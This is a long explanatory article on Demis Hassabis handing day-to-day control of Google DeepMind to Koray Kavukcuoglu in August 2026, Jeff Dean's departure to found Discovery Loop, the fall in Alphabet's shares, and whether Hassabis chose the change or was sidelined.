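# Demis Hassabis's move from running Google DeepMind to chair and Alphabet Chief Scientist

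## The announcement of 5 August 2026 and the people it moved

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded the London lab DeepMind in 2010 and led it, and the larger Google DeepMind that grew out of it, for sixteen years. On 5 August 2026 he stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and the Chief Scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug-design company he had founded. On the same day Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and the other leading figure in its AI research, left with three colleagues to start a company. Press reports soon differed on whether Hassabis had wanted the new role and could have kept the old one, or had lost authority he wanted to keep.

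### From DeepMind to Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for around $650 million, and Hassabis continued to run it from London, according to Cai's Reuters report *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*. The lab became known for research such as AlphaGo, a program that beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Its best-known scientific work is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

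Google created Alphabet as its holding company in October 2015, according to the company profile on Google. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both. Google also had a second AI group, Google Brain, which Dean had co-founded in the United States in 2011. It worked separately from Hassabis's team until 2023, when Pichai merged the two into Google DeepMind after OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had caught Google off guard.

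Pichai and Hassabis set out the terms of the merger in *Google DeepMind*, the 2023 staff announcement. Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit and took charge of developing Google's most capable general AI systems. Dean became Google's Chief Scientist, reporting to Pichai rather than Hassabis, and was to head the most important technical projects, starting with a series of multimodal models, which handle images and other material as well as text. Google calls the resulting family of models Gemini and uses the same name for the app it built on them. So from the beginning Hassabis ran the organisation that made Gemini, while Dean was directly involved in developing the models.

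### What the notes announced

On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis sent messages to staff, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis presented the change as his own decision. He wrote that he felt artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, was "close at hand", so he was handing over his daily operational duties to have time for "the big picture". As chair he would advise the people running Google DeepMind, and he would work with Pichai on strategy and on AGI worldwide. He would stay in London and planned to put more effort into Isomorphic Labs, since he has long held that improving human health should be the first use of AI.

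Pichai gave a similar account in his message, writing that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on outside engagements and that the two had "been long discussing" a role that would let Hassabis give AGI his full attention.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked with Hassabis for 13 years and was already the unit's chief technology officer and Google's Chief AI Architect, took over the operational job. He now oversees Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and Google's developer tools. He reports to Pichai as a senior vice president, and nobody inherited the title of chief executive. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes a memo in which Kavukcuoglu described his main task as delivering the Gemini roadmap and wrote that the unit had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

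Dean, the chief scientist of Google, left on the same day that Hassabis became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Hassabis did not take over Dean's job. Cai describes the Alphabet title as newly created, and the post came with few direct reports.

Both messages were cheerful. Pichai and Hassabis each cited the Gemini app's more than 950 million monthly users, and Hassabis praised progress on the coming Gemini 4. Neither mentioned Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship model that Google had planned to release in June but still had not. Pichai came closest when he wrote of "areas where we need to improve". Such an omission is normal in a staff announcement and is little evidence of why the change happened, but it explains why reporters looked elsewhere for reasons.

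### Jeff Dean and Discovery Loop

Dean had been at Google for 27 years. He and Sanjay Ghemawat built much of the software that lets Google spread enormous computing jobs over many machines. Ghemawat left with him, as did Oriol Vinyals, a research vice president at Google DeepMind, and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain. Pichai's official announcement named only Dean and Ghemawat.

Their company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research. Its founders are building AI systems that propose an experiment, run it, learn from the result and propose the next, with thousands of experiments running at once, according to *Discovery Loop*, a short description by Radical Ventures, one of the company's investors. They are starting with machine learning research, which makes them their own first customer, and intend to move on to engineering, medicine, materials and clean energy.

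Google became a founding investor in the four's startup, Discovery Loop, and agreed to supply computing power for at least the first year, according to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave*. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Dean told the New York Times that, outside a listed company, the team could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

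The loss was still heavy for Google. Dean, Vinyals and Noam Shazeer had until recently been the joint technical leaders of Gemini's development. Shazeer had gone to OpenAI in June, in the same week that Jumper announced a move to Anthropic. By the evening of 5 August, all three Gemini leaders had left within about two months, and the chief executive above them had changed jobs. Cai quotes Brian Mulberry, a market strategist at Zacks Investment Management, who expected the loss of the four founders to "leave a mark for some time".

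A Google spokesperson said in a statement to Axios for *Google's AI leadership shuffle* that the two moves were not linked, despite their shared date. Alphabet did not explain to Reuters what had prompted either move or why they coincided.

The spokesperson's statement that the two moves were "not connected" is believable about their origins but less informative about why both were announced on the same Wednesday. Dean told Wired that the idea for Discovery Loop had come together only in recent weeks. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking who said his change had been at least a year in the making. If both accounts are right, the two plans began separately. One departure could still have hastened the other, and Alphabet had an obvious reason to release the two pieces of news together, as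 Pichai did in a single message.

### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Investors reacted at once. Alphabet's shares closed a little over 4% down, having been more than 5% down at their lowest, according to Liu and Lü (2026) in *Google's market value falls by $180 billion in a day*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Published figures for the fall range from 4% to more than 5%, mostly because some use the closing price and others use prices from during the day.

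The timed reports bear this out:

- Earlier in the day the shares had been up by as much as 1.8%, according to a Barron's item that Mark (2026) reposted as *Google DeepMind CEO and four other AI leaders step down*.
- At 12:13 in New York a news flash, Wallstreetcn's *Google A falls more than 5%*, had them down by over 5%.
- At 12:25 one of Alphabet's two listed classes of share stood at $360.04, a fall of 4.08%, in *Stock Market Update* (2026), from Briefing.com.
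- At 2:43 in the afternoon, more than an hour before trading ended, Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, put the fall at around 5%.
- For the day as a whole Raghunath (2026), in *Alphabet Stock Tumbles Following Major AI Reshuffle and Executive Departure*, gives a fall of 4%, to $362.

So 4% was the fall at the close, and 5% was a fall recorded during the day. A figure of 5.4% has also circulated, which could match the day's low but not the close.

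The 4% fall took more than $180 billion off the value of Alphabet, a company worth roughly $4.5 trillion. Little of the loss came from the wider market. The S&P 500 slipped 0.2% that day and the Nasdaq composite 0.8%, according to Associated Press figures in Altoona Mirror's *Ticker* (2026), and Alphabet is big enough to have caused some of that decline itself. Its shares have had worse days since, including one in late October that was their worst in over 20 years, as Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reports.

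The order of events makes it impossible to establish that the 4% fall in the share price was a reaction to losing Hassabis as chief executive. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Pichai and Hassabis told staff at the end of the London working day, around noon in New York, and that the news about Dean broke minutes later. Commentators attributed the fall to different people. Briefing.com's 12:25 item attributed it to Dean's departure and did not mention Hassabis, while Nolan's report that afternoon led with Hassabis and described the fall as a reaction to "the news". Investors were also already worried about the late flagship model, and two senior resignations on one day may have alarmed them more than either would have alone.

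Even a clean measurement would not settle much here, because shareholders who valued Hassabis as a manager lost that manager whether he chose to leave the role or was forced out. Some insiders also favoured the change. According to Cai's source, senior leaders in Google's cloud business welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment because they expected him to steer Gemini more towards products.

### Two accounts of one decision

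Staff in London wanted to know whether Hassabis, their chief executive, had been promoted or demoted. Google called the new position an expanded role. Press reports have disagreed about whether it was a promotion or a demotion.

In the choice account, Hassabis wanted the new role and could have kept the old one. Albergotti's two sources support this, saying that nobody had forced him out and that he had struggled to find satisfaction in the work of a technology executive. In the sidelined account, he lost authority he would have kept if he could. One version of this account attributes the loss to the late Gemini models, and another to a struggle for control between the London lab and Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Nolan's longer article, based on interviews with three current Google DeepMind engineers and a former employee, supplied material for both versions, but it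 doesn't quote any of the four as saying that Pichai removed him.

The accounts differ on whether Hassabis could have kept the post if he had wanted it. If he could have, he chose to leave; otherwise he was sidelined, no matter how generous his new titles or how warm the messages.

The question is only whether Hassabis could have kept his post, since people often make choices under pressure. Suppose Pichai was content for him to stay, but only in a job built around shipping coding tools on short deadlines, and Hassabis decided he would rather work on science. He would then have chosen to leave, but the account that he was sidelined would be partly right, because the pressure on Google's models would have done much to make leaving attractive. Alternatively, Hassabis may have been glad to go at a time when Pichai would no longer have let him stay. His friends would then be right about what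 he wanted, even though he could not have kept the post.

Testimony that Hassabis had tired of management is evidence about his wishes, while missed release dates may help explain why Google might have wanted somebody else. Neither directly shows what Pichai would have done if Hassabis had asked to keep running Google DeepMind. Only Hassabis and Pichai, who signed the messages of 5 August, are certain to know whether they had that conversation.

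## What the chair and the chief scientist can decide

Hassabis advises Google DeepMind, while Kavukcuoglu and Pichai make its decisions. When Google explained the new arrangement in August 2026, it did not name any decision that Hassabis would still make at the unit.

### Chairing a division

The chair of a company leads its board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. A founder who moves from chief executive to chair may therefore keep a great deal of power. Alphabet's chair is John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University. Alphabet's executive officers are "appointed by and serve at the discretion of our Board", according to its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), so the board could dismiss Pichai, though Hennessy could not do so alone. Hennessy draws up the board's agendas and leads the independent directors'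 separate sessions.

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, not a company, so it has no corporate board. Hassabis called it a "unit" in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, his message to staff at the 2023 merger. The chair of a division has whatever powers the executives above him grant, and they can change those powers without asking shareholders.

In 2023, Hassabis announced a Scientific Board to oversee the progress and direction of the unit's research. It was an internal committee led by Kavukcuoglu. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the board in August 2026.

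The British companies with DeepMind in their names do have boards. The main one is DeepMind Technologies Limited, which dates from 2010. Hassabis was a director from December of that year until 24 January 2014, according to Companies House, the UK's company register. His co-founders Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman left the board on the same day, as did the investors who sat on it. In late 2025 the directors were Kenneth Yi, an attorney whose address on the register is Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and Valentine Bohan, a business executive in Dublin. *Published reports* (2026), a government page on how quickly firms pay their suppliers, shows that Bohan was still signing for the company on 28 July 2026, eight days before the announcement. According to Companies House, a related company, DeepMind Holdings Limited, had three officers in early 2025, and Hassabis had never been one.

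Hassabis ran the lab, and later the merged unit, for twelve years without a seat on the board of DeepMind Technologies. His authority came from his place in Google's management. He therefore neither lost nor gained powers under company law when he moved from chief executive to chair. He would gain them only if he also joined one of these boards, and neither he nor Pichai mentioned a plan for him to do so.

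Even then, a seat on DeepMind Technologies' board would give Hassabis a say over the company's accounts and contracts but little say over which models Google trains. The company sells research services to other Alphabet companies, which paid it £1,325 million in 2024 and employ its whole workforce, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*. The directors leave day-to-day operating decisions to management. They also wrote that the 2023 merger, which put him in charge of Google's main AI effort, had no impact on the company's operations.

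The chair's role depends on what Google has said about it. Pichai wrote that Hassabis would be "advising across models and research". The day after the announcement, Hassabis spoke at a meeting of the whole unit about how AI could advance science and change society. Three people with knowledge of the meeting told Cai that he would focus on those long-term issues as chair, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*.

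A Google spokesperson also told Cai that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for the unit. This is the clearest public statement of who holds power there. It means Kavukcuoglu could release a model that Hassabis thinks is not ready, unless Pichai overruled the decision.

Advisers can still have a lot of influence at Google. Google co-founder Sergey Brin no longer has an executive title, but one of Cai's sources said he had used a founder's implicit power to steer resources towards AI that improves itself. Hassabis has a founder's standing in London and a Nobel Prize, and he may well get his way by persuasion. His position is weaker than Brin's, though, because Brin also sits on Alphabet's board and Hassabis was not among the ten people nominated to it this year.

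### Chief Scientist of Alphabet

The Alphabet title is new, so no predecessor's work indicates what the post involves. An Alphabet spokesperson told Cai that Hassabis would explore research and strategy on the effects of AGI on society, which is consistent with his having few direct reports.

Dean's old title, Chief Scientist of Google, came with the company's most important AI projects. In his 2023 message, Pichai also said Dean would serve both Google DeepMind and Google Research, a separate group, which is why some reports call Dean the chief scientist of Google DeepMind. Hassabis's title is at the parent company, but Pichai attached no project to it. Pichai also did not name a successor to Dean.

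Alphabet owns businesses outside Google, including the self-driving car company Waymo and the drone company Wing. In principle, its chief scientist could direct research in all of them. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis said that he would, and they did not place Google Research under him either.

Nor did they mention a budget for the post or any computing capacity. The second omission may be more serious, because Google is short of its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and its cloud business competes with Google DeepMind for them. One of Cai's sources said that senior people in the cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease the tension over the chips. They evidently see the head of Google DeepMind as the person to bargain with, and Hassabis no longer has that job. Unless Google has given him his own allocation without announcing it, he would have to ask somebody else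 for the chips to run a large experiment.

Alphabet's filings do not show what Hassabis can decide in his new roles. Its April statement to shareholders lists five executive officers: Pichai, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi, president and chief investment officer Ruth Porat, chief business officer Philipp Schindler and chief legal officer Kent Walker. Hassabis was not on that list even when he ran Google DeepMind, and neither were Kavukcuoglu and Dean, so an executive can evidently have a great deal of influence at Google without being an executive officer in the legal sense. The list also predates Hassabis's new title, so it does not show whether the board has since added the chief scientist.

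### Reporting lines and the missing chief executive

Kavukcuoglu was already a senior vice president when he took over. Pichai gave him that rank in June 2025, along with the new post of chief AI architect, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). From then on he reported to Pichai as architect and to Hassabis as Google DeepMind's chief technology officer.

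In August he took over the whole unit and stopped reporting to Hassabis, who had been one of his two bosses. His rank did not change, and The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* describes the end of that reporting line as "the real promotion".

Hassabis's reporting line is less clear. Pichai wrote that Kavukcuoglu would be "reporting to me" but did not say the same about Hassabis, who wrote only that he would work closely with Pichai. The omission probably means little, because Alphabet's chief scientist would normally report to its chief executive, who is Pichai.

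Staff paid more attention to the chief executive title, which nobody inherited. Three engineers told Nolan that without a chief executive, the lab was being partly absorbed into the rest of Google. One called it a "small step" in a trend already under way. Axios reported that some employees read the change the same way, noting that Hassabis had been a chief executive and Kavukcuoglu was only a senior vice president. Google's spokesperson replied to Nolan that the lab would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy.

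The employees have a point about status. Senior vice presidents lead Google's other large groups. Nick Fox, for example, got that title when he took over Search and advertising in 2024. Google DeepMind used to be an exception but now looks like another product group, and Google has begun moving several of DeepMind's non-technical teams into the corporate structure.

It is harder to show that the missing title has weakened the unit. Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Pichai, and besides running the unit he is the architect responsible for putting Gemini into Google's other products. A senior vice president with those responsibilities may well get more out of the rest of the company than a chief executive in London did. The engineers are worried about what he will use that position for, which doesn't depend on his title.

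### What Dean and Raghavan kept

Pichai had twice before moved a senior leader from running large teams to a technical title. He moved Dean in April 2023 and Prabhakar Raghavan, who had been running Google's search and advertising business, in October 2024.

Dean had led Google's AI and research efforts before the merger. Pichai called Dean's new post an "elevated role". But *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) cites two people familiar with the matter who said Dean was moving out of management and would not oversee large teams.

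Dean still kept a lot of influence, because his role as chief scientist included helping to lead Gemini. Under him and Gemini's two other technical leaders, Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, which briefly put the company level with or ahead of its rivals. Three people told Cai that some of the staff under the technical leaders who left in August had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams. Their freedom seems to have depended on working under Dean or one of the others.

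Dean's influence may have faded towards the end. According to The Information, people inside Google said he had become less central to Gemini, although employees still revered him. Albergotti writes that by August he had few direct reports and no major division. Nolan reports that Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in June over Google's contract with the Pentagon, had tried to enlist Dean's support during months of internal campaigning. The campaign failed, but Nolan does not report how Dean responded, so the episode is better evidence of how staff saw him than of what he could achieve.

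Raghavan gave up more responsibilities. As senior vice president, he had been responsible for search, advertising, commerce, maps, the Assistant and the Gemini products, according to Google Research's *Prabhakar Raghavan*. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) wrote that Raghavan had "decided it's time to make a big leap in his own career" and would become Google's Chief Technologist, working with Pichai and other leaders to provide technical direction and strengthen the company's engineering culture. He continued to report to Pichai, according to The American Bazaar.

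The same message moved the team behind the Gemini app from Raghavan's organisation to Google DeepMind, under Hassabis. Less than two years later, Hassabis gave up the team, which is now under Kavukcuoglu.

Raghavan was still Chief Technologist in August 2026. His official Google profile, *Prabhakar Raghavan, Chief Technologist*, describes the job in almost the same words Pichai used in 2024 and does not connect him with any team, product or project. Its featured article is about a search event from 2022, when he still ran search. There is no public sign of a major decision that was his to make, though he may have more influence than the profile suggests, since private advice to a chief executive leaves few traces.

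Dean's case suggests that a technical title at Google carries about as much authority as the project that comes with it. Hassabis's position at Google DeepMind looks more like Raghavan's, because he has a broad brief to advise but Google has not put him in charge of any model or research programme there. Unlike both men, he still runs a company, Isomorphic Labs, where he can hire, spend and set priorities in a way that neither of his new titles allows.

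Hassabis wrote in August that he had "decided that now is the right time" to hand over his duties, which is close to what Pichai wrote about Raghavan. Both statements may be true, but companies use this wording for departures of every kind, so it should carry little weight in judging whether Hassabis chose the move or was sidelined.

### Promotion or demotion

Staff who asked whether Hassabis had moved up or down were asking about both his rank and his authority. Rank is a person's formal standing, meaning their title, the level of the company it belongs to, and the official reporting lines. Authority is the ability to make a decision and have other people carry it out.

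Hassabis's rank rose, or at least did not fall. He moved from heading a division to holding a title at the parent company, and he also became the division's chair. Google's phrase "expanded role" is defensible if it refers to the range of subjects he now deals with.

Hassabis has less authority at Google DeepMind than he did. He handed over daily operational control, meaning the power to set priorities, assign staff and computing capacity, and decide when models ship. Google has said that Kavukcuoglu now has the final say. The word "elevated", which The Information has used for Hassabis, is a poor guide to authority. Pichai used it for Dean when Dean left management, and The American Bazaar used it for Raghavan when he gave up search.

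Until 5 August, Kavukcuoglu reported to Hassabis for his work at Google DeepMind, so Hassabis could have overruled him on a release date or a research budget, even if he rarely wanted to. He can't do that now. The Information also argues that the news "doesn't mean much", since Kavukcuoglu was already running Google DeepMind from day to day and Hassabis was its public face. That is a fair objection to any claim that Hassabis lost control of Gemini overnight, but he did lose the power to take back decisions he had delegated.

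How much the move matters will depend on how often Hassabis and his successor, Kavukcuoglu, disagree. Hassabis wrote that he had total confidence in him. If Kavukcuoglu usually takes Hassabis's advice, the unit may run much as it did before. One engineer told Nolan that some employees were unsure the arrangement would last and wondered whether the chairmanship was a step towards Hassabis leaving the company.

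### The succession to Pichai

Before August, commentators had tipped Hassabis as a possible successor to Pichai, who has been chief executive of Google since 2015 and of Alphabet since 2019. The Next Web reports that some people, whom it does not name, now tip Kavukcuoglu instead. This is speculation, since nothing in the August messages suggested that Pichai was planning to leave.

Alphabet's board would make the decision. According to Alphabet, one of the board's committees, which Hennessy also chairs, oversees management succession planning. The board has made no public commitment to either Hassabis or Kavukcuoglu.

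The change probably hurts Hassabis's chances of succeeding Pichai. Running Google DeepMind put him in charge of the technology that most of Alphabet's products now depend on, and boards tend to look for people who already run something large. In the year before he became Google's chief executive, Pichai was its senior vice president of products and ran most of its best-known services. Kavukcuoglu's rank is therefore no obstacle, and his new job is more like Pichai's old one than Hassabis's new job is.

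There is some case for Hassabis as a future chief executive of Alphabet. He now has a title at the parent company, works regularly with Pichai on strategy, and still runs Isomorphic Labs, though it is a much smaller organisation. It is less clear that he would want the job. The two people who told Albergotti that he found little satisfaction in being a technology executive were talking about running one division, and Alphabet's chief executive also has to deal with advertising, cloud contracts and regulators.

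## How Koray Kavukcuoglu came to run Gemini before the change

By August 2026, Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing the development of Gemini for at least a year. Hassabis still had formal authority over him as chief executive, led the rest of Google DeepMind's research and spoke for the division in public. Both accounts of the change depend on this history. If Hassabis had already handed over Gemini, he gave up little daily work on 5 August, and whether Google sidelined him depends partly on who wanted the earlier handover.

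### An engineer from DeepMind's early years

Kavukcuoglu, a Turkish-born former aerospace engineer, has a doctorate in computer science and worked at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. He joined DeepMind as a researcher in 2012, two years after its founding, according to *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (Albergotti, 2025).

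Kavukcuoglu started the lab's deep learning team. In an August message, Pichai also credited him with leading the way on two of its best-known early systems: DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from screen images, and WaveNet, which generated realistic speech. According to The Next Web, LeCun considers him a great engineer who picked up rare skills in managing research as he rose.

By the time of the 2023 merger, Kavukcuoglu was managing DeepMind's senior researchers. Hassabis told staff that Zoubin Ghahramani, who came from Google Brain, would join "the research leadership team reporting to Koray Kavukcuoglu". Eli Collins, the new vice president of product, joined Hassabis's own leadership team. So Hassabis was one step removed from the merged unit's research managers from its first day. This is normal for the chief executive of a large lab and doesn't show that he had lost interest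 or influence, but it made Kavukcuoglu the obvious person to take on more of Gemini when Hassabis wanted to do less.

### Four people at the top of Gemini

Gemini began shortly before the merger. In March 2023 The Information reported that DeepMind and Google Brain were working on it together, according to The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is putting all his chips on one card*. Hassabis later said in an interview that even Google did not have enough computing power for two projects of that size, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*.

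*Gemini* (2023), the technical report by Anil, Borgeaud, Alayrac and colleagues on the first models, lists four people as heads of the work. Dean and Vinyals were the overall technical leads, responsible for technical direction. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu were the program leads, responsible for "the organizational aspects of the Gemini effort". Contributions within each role were equal, and the names appear in random order.

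The credits list Hassabis and his deputy, Kavukcuoglu, as equals on organisation, and two other people as leading the technical direction. Credits are a poor guide to who prevailed in disagreements, and Hassabis was still Kavukcuoglu's boss, but they do show that Hassabis shared the management of Gemini from the start. Of the four, only Kavukcuoglu still helps to run it.

Two people told Cai that Hassabis reduced his involvement in managing Gemini and passed that responsibility to his deputies shortly after getting the model off the ground in 2023. Cai does not name the deputies. If the two sources are right, Hassabis began to step back while Google was still trying to catch up with ChatGPT, long before the 2026 delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro, so those delays can't be why he first delegated the work.

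According to The Next Web, which gives no source, Hassabis demanded and won more control in 2024 after an embarrassing failure of Google's AI image generation. This is compatible with the other account, because he seems to have gained responsibility for more teams while leaving other people to manage them.

### The Gemini app and the architect's post

Hassabis's formal responsibilities were still growing in October 2024, when he took over the Gemini app team. Pichai expected the move to get new models into the app faster and to make post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training, more efficient. Hassabis now oversaw both the models and the app, and he probably had more formal power at Google than at any other time.

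In April 2025 Google put Josh Woodward, the head of Google Labs, in charge of the app. He had overseen NotebookLM, a popular tool that can turn a user's documents into a podcast-like conversation. Albergotti does not report whether Hassabis or Pichai chose him. In his August message, Hassabis named "Koray, Josh" as the people leading Google DeepMind's work, so by then he regarded Woodward as one of the people he was leaving in charge.

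Kavukcuoglu was promoted to chief AI architect two months after Woodward's appointment. He had already spent months working with product leaders to find uses for Google's models, and had been briefing people around the company on what future models could probably do. The new post made that work official and moved him from London to Mountain View.

Kavukcuoglu now reported to Pichai as well as to Hassabis, so he could take a disagreement about Gemini to Pichai directly. In the published parts of his memo on the appointment, Pichai did not take any decisions away from Hassabis. But Kavukcuoglu was responsible for the models' development and their use across Google, and he worked in the same place as the people who ran the products.

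The Information published a profile of Kavukcuoglu that summer, based on interviews with nine current and former Google employees who had worked directly with him. They said that over the previous two years he had become the person who fixed problems with Google's AI models and managed the large egos at Google DeepMind. Sergey Brin messaged him when he wanted AI chips for a team, a researcher hired or an employee moved to another department.

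Assigning staff and computing capacity is a large part of daily operational control, so this is good evidence that Kavukcuoglu already had much of that control in mid-2025. The profile is also useful because the nine employees spoke a year before the August announcement, when nobody needed to explain why Hassabis was leaving the job. It is less clear how typical Brin's habits were, since most people at Google can't have chips reassigned by sending a message.

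### Who was running it by August 2026

Later reports agree that Kavukcuoglu ran Gemini before he got the title, but some of the claims have much better support than others.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year | Five people, to Cai |
| After June 2025 he became the central figure in Gemini's direction, while some other leaders lost influence | Four people, to Cai |
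| He, rather than Hassabis, was the main contact for Google Cloud even before he moved to California | One person with direct knowledge, to Cai |
| Hassabis had been drifting away from Gemini and consumer AI strategy and handing them to Kavukcuoglu | Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, to Albergotti |
| Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis | One Google DeepMind engineer, to Nolan |
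| Kavukcuoglu, rather than Hassabis, ran the whole division day to day | The Information's own judgement, with no source given |

Cai interviewed seven people for the article, so his counts overlap and should not be added. Five out of seven is still strong support for the claim about model development. Albergotti's two sources may well be friendly to Hassabis, which would give them a reason to describe the handover as gradual and voluntary. Cai's sources had no obvious reason to protect Hassabis, and they give similar dates.

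Hassabis wrote in August that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". The next day, at the meeting of the whole unit, leaders told staff that daily work would stay the same and that Kavukcuoglu would remain in charge of Gemini, according to three of Cai's sources. Google wanted to calm its staff and had good reason to stress continuity. But OODA Loop's *Google’s Koray Kavukcuoglu*, a short news brief from the period after Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, had credited him with leading the work on that model before the change.

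The claim about Google Cloud comes from one person. If true, it matters because Cloud is Google's main source of revenue from AI. Its executives would have been dealing with Kavukcuoglu on money and computing capacity while he still worked in London, before Pichai gave him a post for that purpose. Already knowing him would help explain why they welcomed his appointment in August.

It is harder to establish that Kavukcuoglu ran the whole division. Most of the sourced evidence concerns Gemini, which was the division's largest commercial responsibility, so whoever ran it could easily seem to run everything. The Information's statement appeared in a column on the news. According to The Week's *Google*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler agreed that Kavukcuoglu had already taken over daily operations and that the August change only made this official. Siegler was giving his opinion and did not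 cite new reporting.

Even on Gemini, where Kavukcuoglu had become the most important manager, he still had to negotiate with the other managers. Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer still set the technical direction for most of this period, and two of Cai's sources described disagreements among the project's many leaders over where resources should go. Siegler complained that Google had "too many cooks in the kitchen".

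In the table, only the engineer's remark about reporting lines directly describes Google taking responsibilities away from Hassabis. Albergotti's sources describe the same trend as Hassabis handing them over. A Google spokesperson denied to Nolan that power was shifting to Mountain View, but Nolan does not report a specific answer about the reporting lines. One change on record is that Kavukcuoglu gained a second reporting line, to Pichai, in June 2025. Pichai made that appointment, and the published reports do not show whether Hassabis requested, accepted or argued against it.

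The handover therefore does not settle which account is right. Hassabis would have passed Gemini to a deputy he trusted if he was tired of management, but he might have ended up in the same position if Pichai was gradually working around him. Cai's two sources slightly favour the view that Hassabis chose to step back, because they say he handed over the work himself two years before Pichai created the architect's post.

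### Whether Hassabis was around

Nolan quotes two of her four interviewees, an engineer and a former employee, who thought Hassabis was too distant from the work. The engineer called Brin "incredibly hands-on" but could not remember ever seeing Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. The former employee called Hassabis "known but not seen" and not a very inspiring leader.

A Google spokesperson replied that Hassabis was present and covered both the London and Mountain View time zones. He was often in the London office, where he is based, and regularly visited California.

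These statements conflict less than they seem to. Hassabis could have been in the London building most days without visiting the people working on Gemini, and Nolan does not report which office the engineer worked in. Brin is also an unusual person to compare him with, since few executives of large companies spend their time programming alongside the staff.

The complaints fit with the other evidence, which suggests that Hassabis had left the important decisions about Gemini to his deputies, and they show that at least some of the staff noticed. But two people's impressions can't show how often he came to work, and he could have made every one of those decisions on calls with Kavukcuoglu without the engineers seeing him.

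### What Hassabis still controlled

Hassabis kept more control over the research outside Gemini. Under him, Google DeepMind worked on a wider range of AI projects than its rivals, according to Cai, and it had once encouraged employees to pursue side projects. A 2025 Reuters investigation found that he had in past years worked against some efforts that could have brought Alphabet new revenue or a stronger position in AI. His allies at Google rejected the suggestion that he neglected the business. Whatever his motives, he had real power if he could obstruct commercial projects, at least in the years the investigation covered.

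Hassabis's control over appointments is harder to assess. In 2023 he announced who would join his leadership team, and he was one of five people who chose the members of the Scientific Board. He presumably kept a large say over the division's senior jobs for as long as he was chief executive. But Pichai made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect, the appointment that did most to change who ran Gemini, and Brin was going to Kavukcuoglu about hires and transfers. By 2026 Hassabis was probably sharing control over appointments with Pichai and Kavukcuoglu.

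Hassabis was still the division's public voice. In February 2026 he told Fortune's editor-in-chief that Google was rediscovering its old habit of shipping products quickly, and that "we've really got into our groove". He called Google DeepMind the company's "engine room", and said Brin was "in the weeds, programming" while Larry Page was involved more strategically. The headline on Lichtenberg's article called Hassabis the "Google Gemini boss". Sen (2026) recalls in *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* that a Fortune cover profile a month earlier had portrayed him as the man steering Google's AI effort.

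By then, according to five of Cai's sources, Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing Gemini's development for months. Outsiders were therefore likely to think the August news meant Gemini was losing its manager, even though Kavukcuoglu was staying. Albergotti writes that Hassabis had become the face of Google's AI work but was not focused on the part that most affected Google's standing against rivals.

Most staff learned of the change only as it became public, and Nolan reports that employees in London were shocked. Their reaction suggests that Hassabis mattered to them as more than a manager of Gemini. One engineer told her that colleagues were upset about his exit and about losing some of DeepMind's identity and its separation from Alphabet, which he had continued to represent after Kavukcuoglu took over the models.

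## The case that Hassabis chose the change

People who believe that Hassabis chose to stop running Google DeepMind can point to what he and Pichai wrote on 5 August, how he had spent the previous year, a friend's account of his mood, and the preference for science over products that he has expressed in interviews for years. This evidence makes it likely that he was willing to go. It is much weaker evidence that Pichai would have let him carry on as before.

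### What Hassabis and Pichai wrote

Hassabis told staff he had decided that "now is the right time" to hand over his daily duties. Taken literally, that is a claim to have decided the timing. He could have written it whether the plan was his own idea or one that Pichai had been urging on him for months.

Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on AGI. This fits Albergotti's report that the change had been at least a year in the making. But neither Pichai nor Hassabis wrote about who had started those discussions or what other arrangements they had considered.

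Hassabis described the move as his decision. Pichai did not, nor did he write that Hassabis wanted the new role or had asked for it. He wrote only that he could not imagine a better person for the work and that it was Hassabis's "life's work and purpose". In the same message he wrote that Dean "wants to try something new", much as he had written about Raghavan in 2024. The omission may be an accident of drafting, since Hassabis's own message appeared directly below Pichai's.

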